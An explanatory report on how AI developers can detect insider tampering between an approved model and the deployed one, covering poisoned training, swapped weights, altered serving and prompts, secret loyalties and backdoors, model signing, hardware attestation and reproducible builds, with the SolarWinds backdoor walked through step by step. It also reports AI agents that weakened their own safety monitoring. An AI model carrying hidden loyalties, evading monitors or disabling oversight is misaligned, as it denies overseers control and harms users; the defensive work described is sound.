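# Detecting unauthorized changes between the approved and the deployed version of an AI model

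## What gets approved, what gets deployed, and where an insider could make a change

A company that develops an AI model tests one version before release and then runs it on a large fleet of servers that answer users. Detecting unauthorized changes means checking that those servers run that version, or a later one the company also tested, and finding out what happened if they don't. Software companies have tools for the same problem, but these only partly carry over to AI models. A programmer can sometimes spot malicious code by reading it, but nobody can tell how a language model will behave by reading its *weights*, the hundreds of billions of numbers learned in training that make up most of the model and determine what it computes.

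The *approved version* is the exact set of weights, settings and prompts that passed the developer's release review. The *deployed version* is what the servers run when a user sends a request. *Tampering* is a deliberate change to the model or how it is served, made without approval from anyone authorized to give it. Bugs and approved updates also make the two versions differ, so a difference is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering. A developer needs a *reference model*, a protected copy of the approved version, to detect any difference.

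### From training to the user's screen

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. OpenAI described its post-training process for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff train the model on ideal responses written by people or by other models, then have it answer prompts, score the answers and adjust the weights so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and the final checkpoint becomes the candidate for release.

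Release review comes next. OpenAI puts a candidate through fixed test sets in areas such as math and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and then an A/B test, in which a small number of real users get the candidate while the rest keep the old model. During an A/B test, a developer can legitimately serve two versions at once, one of them still under review, so a monitor that doesn't account for the test will raise a false alarm.

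Engineers usually convert the checkpoint before it goes to the servers, often by *quantization*, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one, which slightly changes the model's outputs. A compiler then translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimizations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One approved checkpoint can therefore become several builds, which engineers expect to behave alike.

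The *serving stack*, the software and hardware that load the weights, run the model, choose its words and route requests, does more to shape an answer than its name suggests. For each next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score z for every candidate. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how:

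$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The weights are the same in both cases.

The *system prompt* is text that the operator puts before every conversation, with instructions on such things as the assistant's tone and what it should refuse. The model processes this text along with the user's message, so an edit takes effect as soon as the servers load it. In April 2025, OpenAI changed a live model's system prompt late on a Sunday night, whereas replacing the model itself took around 24 hours.

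Finally, routing software decides which servers handle a request, and sometimes which model. According to Anthropic's help pages, automated classifiers check every request to its Claude Fable 5 model and openly redirect requests about subjects such as offensive hacking to its Opus models.

Ordinary faults show how much these late stages matter. The three bugs InfoQ reported affected Claude in August and September 2025, and none involved a change to the weights. In its worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model. A wrong setting on one group of servers corrupted output. A compiler bug disrupted the step that selects the most probable next tokens, affecting another model for almost two weeks. Users noticed problems, but the symptoms differed by platform and did not point to a single cause.

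### Six insider routes

An *insider route* is a point between training and the user's screen at which someone with internal access could alter behavior. The person may be an employee, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. The routes, in the order in which they occur along the path:

| Route | What the insider changes | Access the insider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Training data, scoring or data filters, before approval | Write access to post-training data or training code |
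| Swapped weights | The weights themselves, replaced or edited after approval | Write access to stored weights, or the power to send a file to production |
| Altered conversion | The quantizing, compiling or packaging step | Control of the conversion scripts, the compiler or the machines that run them |
| Altered serving | Serving code, settings or routing rules | Permission to release serving code or configuration |
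| Altered system prompt | The standing instructions | Permission to edit a piece of text |
| Altered evidence | The tests, the logs or the reference model | Write access to wherever the developer keeps them |

Outsiders can attempt a weak form of data poisoning by planting text on the public web and hoping that a developer collects it for training. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who can also study the filters and shape the data to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data.

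That vetting does not protect against someone swapping the weights. Banerjee points out in a separate essay that a company may have kept its training data clean and still serve a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Crude edits are a lesser worry because they are easier to detect. Weights set to zero are visible, and random noise sharply raises the model's error rate compared with the values logged for earlier checkpoints. Banerjee would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped even those checks, and a carefully trained replacement model would show neither sign.

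Altered conversion comes with natural cover, since the converted file differs from the approved checkpoint even when everyone has behaved properly.

The most instructive public case of altered serving is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the company announced that it would limit the model's usefulness for some AI development work in ways users could not see. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods: modified prompts, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs, to push its behavior one way) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. After researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", Anthropic walked back the policy (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The limits were not tampering, because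 Anthropic had authorized them, but an insider could use the same methods without authorization, and a check of only the main weights file would not detect the change.

Altering the system prompt takes the least skill. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists it among the ways to make a model covertly serve someone, and xAI reported an unauthorized change to the prompt of its Grok chatbot in May 2025. Poisoned training can also leave a behavior dormant until a *trigger* appears, such as a phrase, topic, user or date, and Banerjee and Aarne observe that a malicious system prompt could supply that trigger. Release testers would then have examined the model without it. Changes to the software around a model can also affect its answers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced worse answers in its coding products to changes that did not affect its API, the direct interface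 to the model.

Altering evidence does not affect what users see. It hides a change made by another route, by removing the test that would fail, the log entry that names the editor or the reference that would not match. Automated monitors can be compromised too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness that testers could miss it.

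This access does not closely follow seniority. Junior engineers work directly with data, training code and weights. Executives seldom touch them, but Banerjee and Aarne note that they can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as business need and influence the review itself. AI agents now have write access inside laboratories too, and in October 2026 OpenAI described two that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize each production deployment and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. This is a strong control against a lone engineer, but a much weaker one if everyone who signs reports to the person they ought to be checking.

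### No change expected, or change expected

Suppose a developer approved a model in March, has released nothing since, and wants to know in April whether the servers still run it. No change is expected, so any difference needs an explanation, and the developer can search for differences without guessing what an insider might want. Comparing files is an exact test, because even one altered bit counts as a difference. Comparing outputs requires a statistical test, because even an untouched model may answer the same question differently twice, due to random sampling and small numerical effects (*nondeterminism*). A difference in outputs therefore counts only if it exceeds the *noise floor*, the range of differences that an unchanged model shows against itself.

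Suppose the developer approved an update between the two versions being compared. Even a little further training typically changes nearly every weight slightly, so comparing the files shows only that they differ, as expected. It is far harder to tell whether the approved work accounts for all the differences, because nobody can fully predict what a round of training will do to a model. A patient insider would therefore wait for an update and make the unauthorized change during it. The wait could be short, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly a year, and each could merge many separately tested adjustments.

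The two situations alternate. Once reviewers approve an update, it becomes the new reference, and nobody expects a change until the next update. Anything an insider slipped in during the update becomes part of that reference.

Converting a model necessarily changes its files but should leave its behavior nearly the same, so a difference in the files isn't enough to show that someone made an unauthorized change. A developer can remove most of this ambiguity by also keeping a reference for each converted build. The developer can then check later copies for an exact match with that reference, provided that no one tampered with the conversion itself.

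### The contaminated reference

Comparing a deployed model with a reference cannot detect a change made before the reference was approved. Suppose an insider poisons training so that the model misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears. Testers never type the phrase, so the model passes review and the developer stores a copy as the reference. The deployed files then match the reference, both copies give the same answers to recorded requests within the noise floor, and the difference between their weights is exactly zero. These results are correct, because the servers do run the approved version, but that version already contains the backdoor.

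Finding such a change means examining the training data, probing the model for hidden behavior, or comparing it with a model from outside the contaminated lineage, such as another developer's model or an earlier checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint helps only if it predates the poisoning, and even then its weights should differ from the approved version's because training continued, so a difference alone doesn't reveal tampering. The developer also can't simply check the weights during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, they change too often to have a stable fingerprint, and saving the full state at every step would probably exceed storage capacity. They see some promise in training runs that auditors could repeat exactly, but regard this as a research problem. Contamination can also spread, because developers increasingly train new models on text generated by existing ones.

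If an insider changes a model before approval, the change has to survive the rest of training and then the release review. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), argues that this is difficult, because a hidden behavior planted nine months into a year-long run could fade in the last three months unless the attacker also trains the model to resist correction. The attacker can avoid this fading by planting the behavior at the very end of training or by swapping the weights after approval. Comparing the deployed model with an approved reference blocks the swap, which pushes the attacker back towards the harder task of changing the model before approval.

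### How seriously to take the threat

Information security aims to protect confidentiality (keeping secrets in), integrity (keeping systems free of unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping systems running). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers neglect integrity. Outages cost revenue, so developers have a commercial reason to maintain availability, and RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but integrity had no equivalent. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, though the categories overlap when a state recruits an employee.

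There is little public evidence about hostile insiders at AI companies. In October 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against an OpenAI engineer who allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The alleged eavesdropping makes hostile insiders more plausible, but it has little bearing on whether any would alter a model.

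Researchers worry most about a *secret loyalty*, a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. Kwon and colleagues add two conditions: someone must have caused the disposition deliberately, and operators, auditors and users must not know of it. They classify loyalties by how widely the model acts on them, from only when given a single password to whenever a promising opportunity arises, and by how much the model decides for itself what to do. The closest real-world case fits this definition poorly. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, but xAI, Musk's company, attributed this to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Laboratory evidence is stronger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with narrow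 loyalties that auditors mostly failed to detect from inputs and outputs alone.

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can cause catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. The attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty without side effects that reveal it, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and placed well enough to act on it. Banerjee considers the first condition met or nearly met and the second the least certain. The third is met when AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

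Banerjee nonetheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model accidentally acquires bad goals from training. A defender can rerun the attacker's procedure and study the traces it leaves, although Banerjee calls this a weak claim. The attacker would probably need an AI research agent and would have to instruct it in plain language that others could read. Catching an attacker once largely removes that attacker. An attacker who gets into one company has probably not got into all of them, so models from different developers can check one another. There are also few plausible principals, perhaps 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 counting every relevant technical insider, so auditors can test for loyalty to each. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise treats the existence of a specific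 principal as an advantage for defenders.

The argument from chat logs seems the weakest of these. It assumes that the logs are intact and that someone beyond the attacker's influence reads them, yet Banerjee's leading suspects include executives and technical leads who can bypass monitoring. The list of names and the cross-check between developers are stronger, and both would still work if the reference were contaminated. But an auditor who guesses the right principal may still never produce the trigger. The cross-check also needs rivals of comparable ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

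## Signing the approved model and checking what the servers load

When reviewers approve a model, the developer can record exactly which files they approved, and every server can check its copy against that record before answering users. Software distributors have done this for decades with hashes and digital signatures, and a common standard for signing AI models has existed since 2025.

### From a folder of files to a signed approval

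A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always produces the same number, changing a single bit produces a very different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A 32-byte hash is therefore enough to identify half a terabyte of weights.

A hash alone doesn't show who approved the file. For that, the approver uses a pair of linked keys: a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which lets anyone check them but not make them. The procedure then runs as follows:

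1. A release tool hashes each approved file, $h_i = H(f_i)$.
2. The tool writes each hash beside its file's path in a list, the manifest: $M = \{(\text{path}_1, h_1), \dots, (\text{path}_n, h_n)\}$.
3. The approver signs the manifest with the private key: $s = \text{Sign}_{sk}(M)$.
4. The tool submits the signature to an append-only log.
5. Before loading the model, each server hashes its own files, compares the results with $M$, and uses the public key to confirm that $s$ is a valid signature on $M$.

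One signature has to cover the whole manifest because a large model spans many files. If the approver signed each file separately, an insider could pair this month's weights with last year's configuration and every signature would still be valid.

The log lets people other than the signer see the signatures. Its operator regularly publishes a single hash of all the entries so far. If the operator later deletes or rewrites an entry, anyone who kept an earlier hash can show that the history has changed. An insider who signs an unreviewed model therefore leaves a record, but this helps only if somebody compares the log with the list of approved releases.

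The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published its model-signing format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a manifest that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Developers can sign with keys they manage themselves or through Sigstore, an open-source signing system that removes the need to guard a long-lived key. *No, not RSA-2048*, an account of a Sigstore flaw by the security company Chainguard, explains that Sigstore ties a fresh key to a login identity, such as an email address or an automated build job, and issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The signer discards the key after use. A timestamp or an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, later shows that the signing happened within those ten minutes.

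NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog with the OpenSSF format since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The package listing for the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes it as alpha software. On November 22, 2026, Chainguard reported a serious flaw in Sigstore, which accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed signature was valid for every message. An attacker who stole a single login token could therefore keep signing new files indefinitely. The maintainers released fixes the same day, but a server with an old copy of the verifier may still be vulnerable.

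NVIDIA instructs customers to verify a model after downloading it and before deploying it, which protects against a tampered download. But an insider who can write to a server's disk could swap the files after that check and before the model loads. The loading program should therefore hash the bytes as it reads them into memory, at every restart.

### What the manifest has to cover

Several files much smaller than the weights determine what goes into the computation and what comes out. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers a model processes, so an insider who swaps two of its entries makes the model process one word as another. The chat template inserts markers that separate the user's words from the operator's, and an edited template can add an instruction to every conversation. Sampling settings can make chosen words more likely or rule them out. Adapters, the add-ons produced by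 parameter-efficient fine-tuning, are separate files that change the model's behavior.

A toy model shows how little this takes. Suppose a model has to recommend supplier P or supplier Q. Its input is $x = (1, u)$, where $u$ is 1 if the user writes from a government address and 0 otherwise. The approved weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the scores $Wx$ are 2 for P and 1 for Q, whatever the value of $u$. At temperature 1 the model recommends P about 73% of the time. An insider now adds an adapter, which the server multiplies out and adds to the weights in memory:

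$$W + BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary users still get scores of 2 and 1. For government users the scores are 2 and 4, and the model recommends Q about 88% of the time. The file that holds $W$ still contains the numbers 2, 0, 1 and 0, so its hash matches the manifest. In a real model, a typical adapter for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns might hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. The insider could get a similar effect without any training by adding one sentence to the system prompt about which supplier to favor. The unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in 2025 would have passed any check that covered only weights.

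Two recent designs give a fair idea of what a complete manifest should list. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider commit to the weights and their number formats, the tokenizer, the templates, any hidden text the provider injects, the sampling rule and the conditions for ending an answer. Song notes that everything except the weights is small, so including it adds little overhead. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets outsiders rerun a request and compare the answers, also fixes the software container, GPU type, driver version and random seed. Each converted build needs its own reference manifest, because a signature on the original weights does not cover the quantized file that people actually run (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

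The server may load unlisted files along with the right ones, so the loader should stop when it finds an adapter or template that the manifest does not include. The serving code should also take its prompt and settings only from signed files. This is awkward in practice because companies change prompts and routing rules much more often than weights. If signing a prompt takes a day, engineers will build a way around it. They seem more likely to keep following a process that requires quick approval by a second person, with its own signature and log entry, than a rule that treats every prompt edit as a model release.

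A signature on last year's model remains valid, so an insider could load an approved version that the company withdrew because it was easy to manipulate. Servers therefore need a signed list of current versions, including any candidate in an A/B test.

### Hardware attestation

An administrator who controls a server can make the program that checks the files report success whatever it finds. Hardware attestation moves part of the check into a chip. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected region that even the machine's administrator cannot read or modify. The hardware hashes the code that starts there and signs the hash with a key built into the platform. Someone on another machine checks this signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with the expected value.

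*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a server program that hashes the weights as it loads them and places the hash in the signed evidence, so the chip does not need to hash the weights itself. A verifier can trust this hash because the chip has attested the program that computed it. The launch measurement covers only the starting state, but Linux can also hash files as programs open them later and add each hash to a register that the operating system cannot rewrite. With a suitable policy, this would also record the hash of an adapter loaded after launch.

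Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on one eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured serving lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while poorly configured software lost 30–40%. They measured only performance, not whether the protection holds.

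Several companies sell or have proposed versions of this for AI. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added protected inference to its Model Vault product in September 2026 and plans to open the serving code to auditors (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). That month the security company OPAQUE released a standard that keeps weights encrypted until a server proves that it meets conditions the model's builder has signed. Pogorelec (2026) cautions in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Most of these products aim to keep customers'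 data or the weights secret from whoever runs the machines, and detecting an insider's change is a by-product.

Attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is harmless, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses. If a developer attests a serving program that already contains an insider's steering vector, the evidence will still be valid. Song adds that attestation ties the check to particular GPUs and does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This could leave a large part of the fleet unchecked at a company like Anthropic, which serves one model on all three kinds of hardware.

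Physical access is another weakness. Imamura cites an attack, TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys by tapping a server's memory connections with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Anyone who holds such a key can forge evidence, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signer used a stolen copy of the key. Imamura proposes placing the audit machines with a neutral host. A developer that rents its servers from a cloud company already gets some of this benefit, because its own staff can't physically reach the servers.

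Cryptographic proof could remove the dependence on chip makers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. It lets a provider commit to a model once and then prove that this model produced a given response. The prototype handles a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary serving, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. If the 72 figure is right, a developer that proved one response in a thousand, chosen at random, would use about 7% more GPU capacity. This would soon expose a wholesale swap of the model, but probably not a change that affects a handful of users.

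Song's variant needs less computing power because it checks only a sample of each computation, but this weakens its guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song accepts this because the design targets providers who cut costs by running a cheaper model. An insider who wants to change one recommendation would need to replace far fewer tokens, and so could pass the check.

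### Who holds the key and the reference

A signature shows that someone with access to the key signed these exact bytes, but not whether the signer was honest. Similarly, a hash can show that files haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not that they were ever the right files (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). If an open-source software registry signs whatever an account uploads, a release pushed with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a real one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). If the person who signs an AI model is the insider, every server will verify the altered model and load it.

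The team that ships a model should therefore not control the signing key, the reference or the program that compares them. Otherwise one compromised engineer can alter the weights, write a new manifest and sign it. OpenSSF notes that the people who train a model are generally not the people who deploy it, so companies already have a natural place to divide the work. The group that runs the release review could sign, a security team could store the reference and run the checks, and the deployment team could have read-only access to the manifest.

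Splitting the signing key among several people reduces the dependence on any one reviewer. EigenAI splits a decryption key among several holders, and any group smaller than a set number learns nothing useful from its shares. A developer could split its signing key the same way and require, say, three of five people from different parts of the company to sign. The verifier needs similar protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with stolen weights, suggests running several verification servers in isolated environments, each under an independent team, so that an attacker who has taken over the serving machines would still have to compromise the verification servers.

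These measures help little if all five keyholders report to the executive who wants the change. The easiest protection against that executive is probably to keep a copy of the manifest's hash outside the company, in a public log or with an auditor. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and nobody inside the company can quietly revise it afterwards. The company could still sign a bad model, but it could not later pretend to have approved a different one. It is harder to decide where to keep the reference weights, because a thief would want a complete copy. Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging among the basic defenses, alongside access controls and insider-threat programs. A tamper-proof log should record everyone who reads or replaces the reference weights.

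### Which insider routes this catches

Nondeterminism can't hide a change to a file, but a routine update can hide an unauthorized change made before signing, because that change gets a valid signature along with the approved work.

| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Never, by this check | Always, because the signed files already contain the behavior |
| Swapped weights | Servers verify as they load, and the insider cannot sign | The insider holds the key, or can disable the check on a server without attestation |
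| Altered conversion | The change comes after the converted build is signed | The change happens during conversion, before anyone signs the build |
| Altered serving | The manifest or attestation covers the code, settings and adapters | Settings or routing rules arrive from an unsigned source while the server runs |
| Altered system prompt | The server accepts only signed prompts | The manifest covers only the model's files |
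| Altered evidence | Someone outside the insider's control holds the log or the manifest's hash | One person or reporting line controls the key, the log and the verifier |

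## Rebuilding the shipped files independently, and the lesson of SolarWinds

An approver who signs a converted model vouches for everything in it, including anything an insider added without authorization during the conversion. Hackers exploited the same gap in ordinary software in 2020, when they hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' main product. A developer can close much of this gap by having someone else repeat the conversion on a separate machine and comparing the two results byte for byte.

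### How SolarWinds shipped a backdoor under its own signature

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to monitor their computer networks. The company's engineers write source code, and a build server compiles it into the files that customers install. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. They began inserting the real backdoor, later named SUNBURST, on February 20, 2020, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*.

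The hackers never changed the stored source code. They installed a program on the build server that altered one file for the few minutes that each build took. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how this program worked:

1. Once a second, it checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running.
2. If so, it read the tool's instructions from memory to find out whether the product was Orion.
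3. It compared the hash of one Orion source file with an expected value, probably because a mismatched file could have made the build fail and sent engineers looking for the cause.
4. It backed up that file and put a version containing the backdoor in its place, which the build tool then compiled.
5. When the build ended, it restored the original file and deleted the backup.

The hackers also switched off compiler warnings around their code, so that nothing odd appeared in the build logs. Anyone who read the source code before or after a build would have seen only SolarWinds' own work.

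SolarWinds then signed the compiled files as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) identified a backdoored component with a genuine SolarWinds signature dated March 24, 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded affected versions, which the company released between March and June. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* puts the number of customers hacked through the backdoor at fewer than 100, while CyberScoop reports that the wider campaign hit nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. After installation, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks, and it disguised its network traffic as Orion's own.

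FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor after following up a login alert. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November 2020 someone other than the employee had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation. The earliest trace of the intruders led to a server running SolarWinds software, where nothing looked wrong, so FireEye decompiled the software, turning the compiled files back into readable code. In the GBH interview *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020), Mandia said that this covered over 4,000 executable files and produced millions of lines to search.

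FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on December 12, more than eight months after the March signature. By then two customers had reported suspicious activity that SolarWinds now thinks may have come from the backdoor. SolarWinds had investigated one of those reports with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause.

The signature on Orion correctly showed that SolarWinds had released the file. It could not show that the file matched SolarWinds' source code, and nobody had compared the two. An AI developer in the same position would have a harder time than FireEye did, because a file of 4-bit weights contains no readable code to recover. To find a change, someone has to compare the file with a copy that they have good reason to trust.

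Compiling the same source code on a clean machine would have produced a different Orion file from the one SolarWinds shipped. That would have exposed the backdoor only if untampered builds of Orion were always identical, since otherwise engineers would have attributed the mismatch to normal variation. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* reports that the company has since made the builds of all its products deterministic. SolarWinds also began building its software in three environments with separate login credentials and comparing the results, so an attacker would have to break into all three.

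### What a reproducible build requires

A *reproducible build* gives identical bytes to anyone who repeats it from the same inputs. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists these inputs as the source code, the build instructions and the build environment, which includes the versions of the compiler and every library used. Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Build tools often record the current time or the name of the build folder in their output, and Levsen's slide on common causes lists mostly timestamps. Developers can usually remove such details or set them to a fixed value.

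Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages, has gone further with this than almost anyone. When one of its servers builds a package, it writes a small file that records the build environment. An independent machine can use that file to install the same versions of the tools, rebuild the package and compare the result bit for bit with the one Debian distributes. Levsen runs one such service and asks other people to set up their own, so that nobody has to rely on a single rebuilder.

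The project's contributors have fixed more than 4,300 bugs over about 12 years. Levsen reports that 96.9% of packages in bookworm, Debian's 2023 release, were reproducible in tests that build each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In May 2026, the service that rebuilds what Debian actually ships matched 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors in forky, the release that Debian is now preparing. That month, Debian began to block new packages that nobody can reproduce, as well as updates to existing packages that stop being reproducible, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. The match rate was lower for security updates to the trixie release, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages were responsible for the failures. An insider would probably prefer to hide a change in an urgent update like these, because people want to install them quickly.

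A matching rebuild shows that the shipped file came from the stated source, but if that source contains a backdoor, so will every honest rebuild. Rebuilders can also share a tampered tool. Schneier, in *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, compares the SolarWinds attack to a thought experiment from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, in which a compiler secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself. If all the rebuilders download that compiler from the same place, their outputs will match and all contain the backdoor. A rebuilder should therefore start from a fresh machine and compile the build tools from reviewed source code. Copying SolarWinds' existing build server would also have copied SUNSPOT, the malware that inserted the backdoor.

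Outsiders can rebuild Debian because its source code is public. An AI developer will not hand out its weights, so the rebuilder has to be a separate team inside the company or an auditor working on the company's premises. That team needs its own machines and credentials and, if possible, its own reporting line.

### Rebuilding a converted model

Quantization can be treated as a build. It starts from full-precision weights W and produces a smaller file Q:

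$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

Here θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. C is calibration data, a file of statistics about which weights matter most, made by running the model on sample text. M covers the tokenizer, the chat template and other small files. E is the environment, which includes the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the processor type and the floating-point settings. A rebuilder who knows all of these should get the same Q.

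Liu and Tsai checked whether people who publish quantized models disclose enough for others to rebuild and verify the files. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. Of these, 198 contained model weights. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it, so a rebuilder who insists on a complete record could not verify any of them. In 148 cases, the source weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the environment was missing.

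Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild some files anyway. They chose four repositories from a publisher who discloses more than most, each with a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight files exactly. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor.

One missing setting was the exact recipe. The label on a 4-bit file suggests a single standard format, but the publisher had kept some of the model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights) at higher precision. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of one small model, every file matched if they used the recipe, but none did if they relied on the label. The eighth file in the main trial came from an older version of the conversion program, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu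 and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the publisher's.

The other missing setting controls how the compiler handles rounding. Conversion involves many calculations of the form a × b + c, and some processors can do the multiplication and addition as one fused operation that rounds once instead of twice. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and rounds after multiplying would calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 as 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. With the fused operation, it would get 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, so the difference is far smaller, but it can still change what the conversion program stores.

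The program stores weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale s and a code of a few bits for each weight, and the serving software recovers each weight as roughly s times its code. The program searches for the s that gives the smallest total error. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference decides between them. Suppose one build chooses s = 0.301 and another chooses s = 0.299. A weight of 0.75 divided by 0.301 is 2.49, which rounds to a code of 2, but divided by 0.299 it is 2.51, which rounds to 3. The serving software will then read the same original weight as 0.602 in one file and 0.897 in the other. Most real differences are much smaller, but any difference changes the file's hash.

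Stripping out timestamps doesn't help here, because the variation is in the weights themselves. Either everyone must use a setting under which their machines agree, or the publisher must record the environment precisely enough for others to copy it. Switching off fused operations made the output for each of the four formats Liu and Tsai compared identical on two types of processor. Any loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 with fused operations off and 10.744 by default. As of September 2026, the conversion program still did not switch them off by default.

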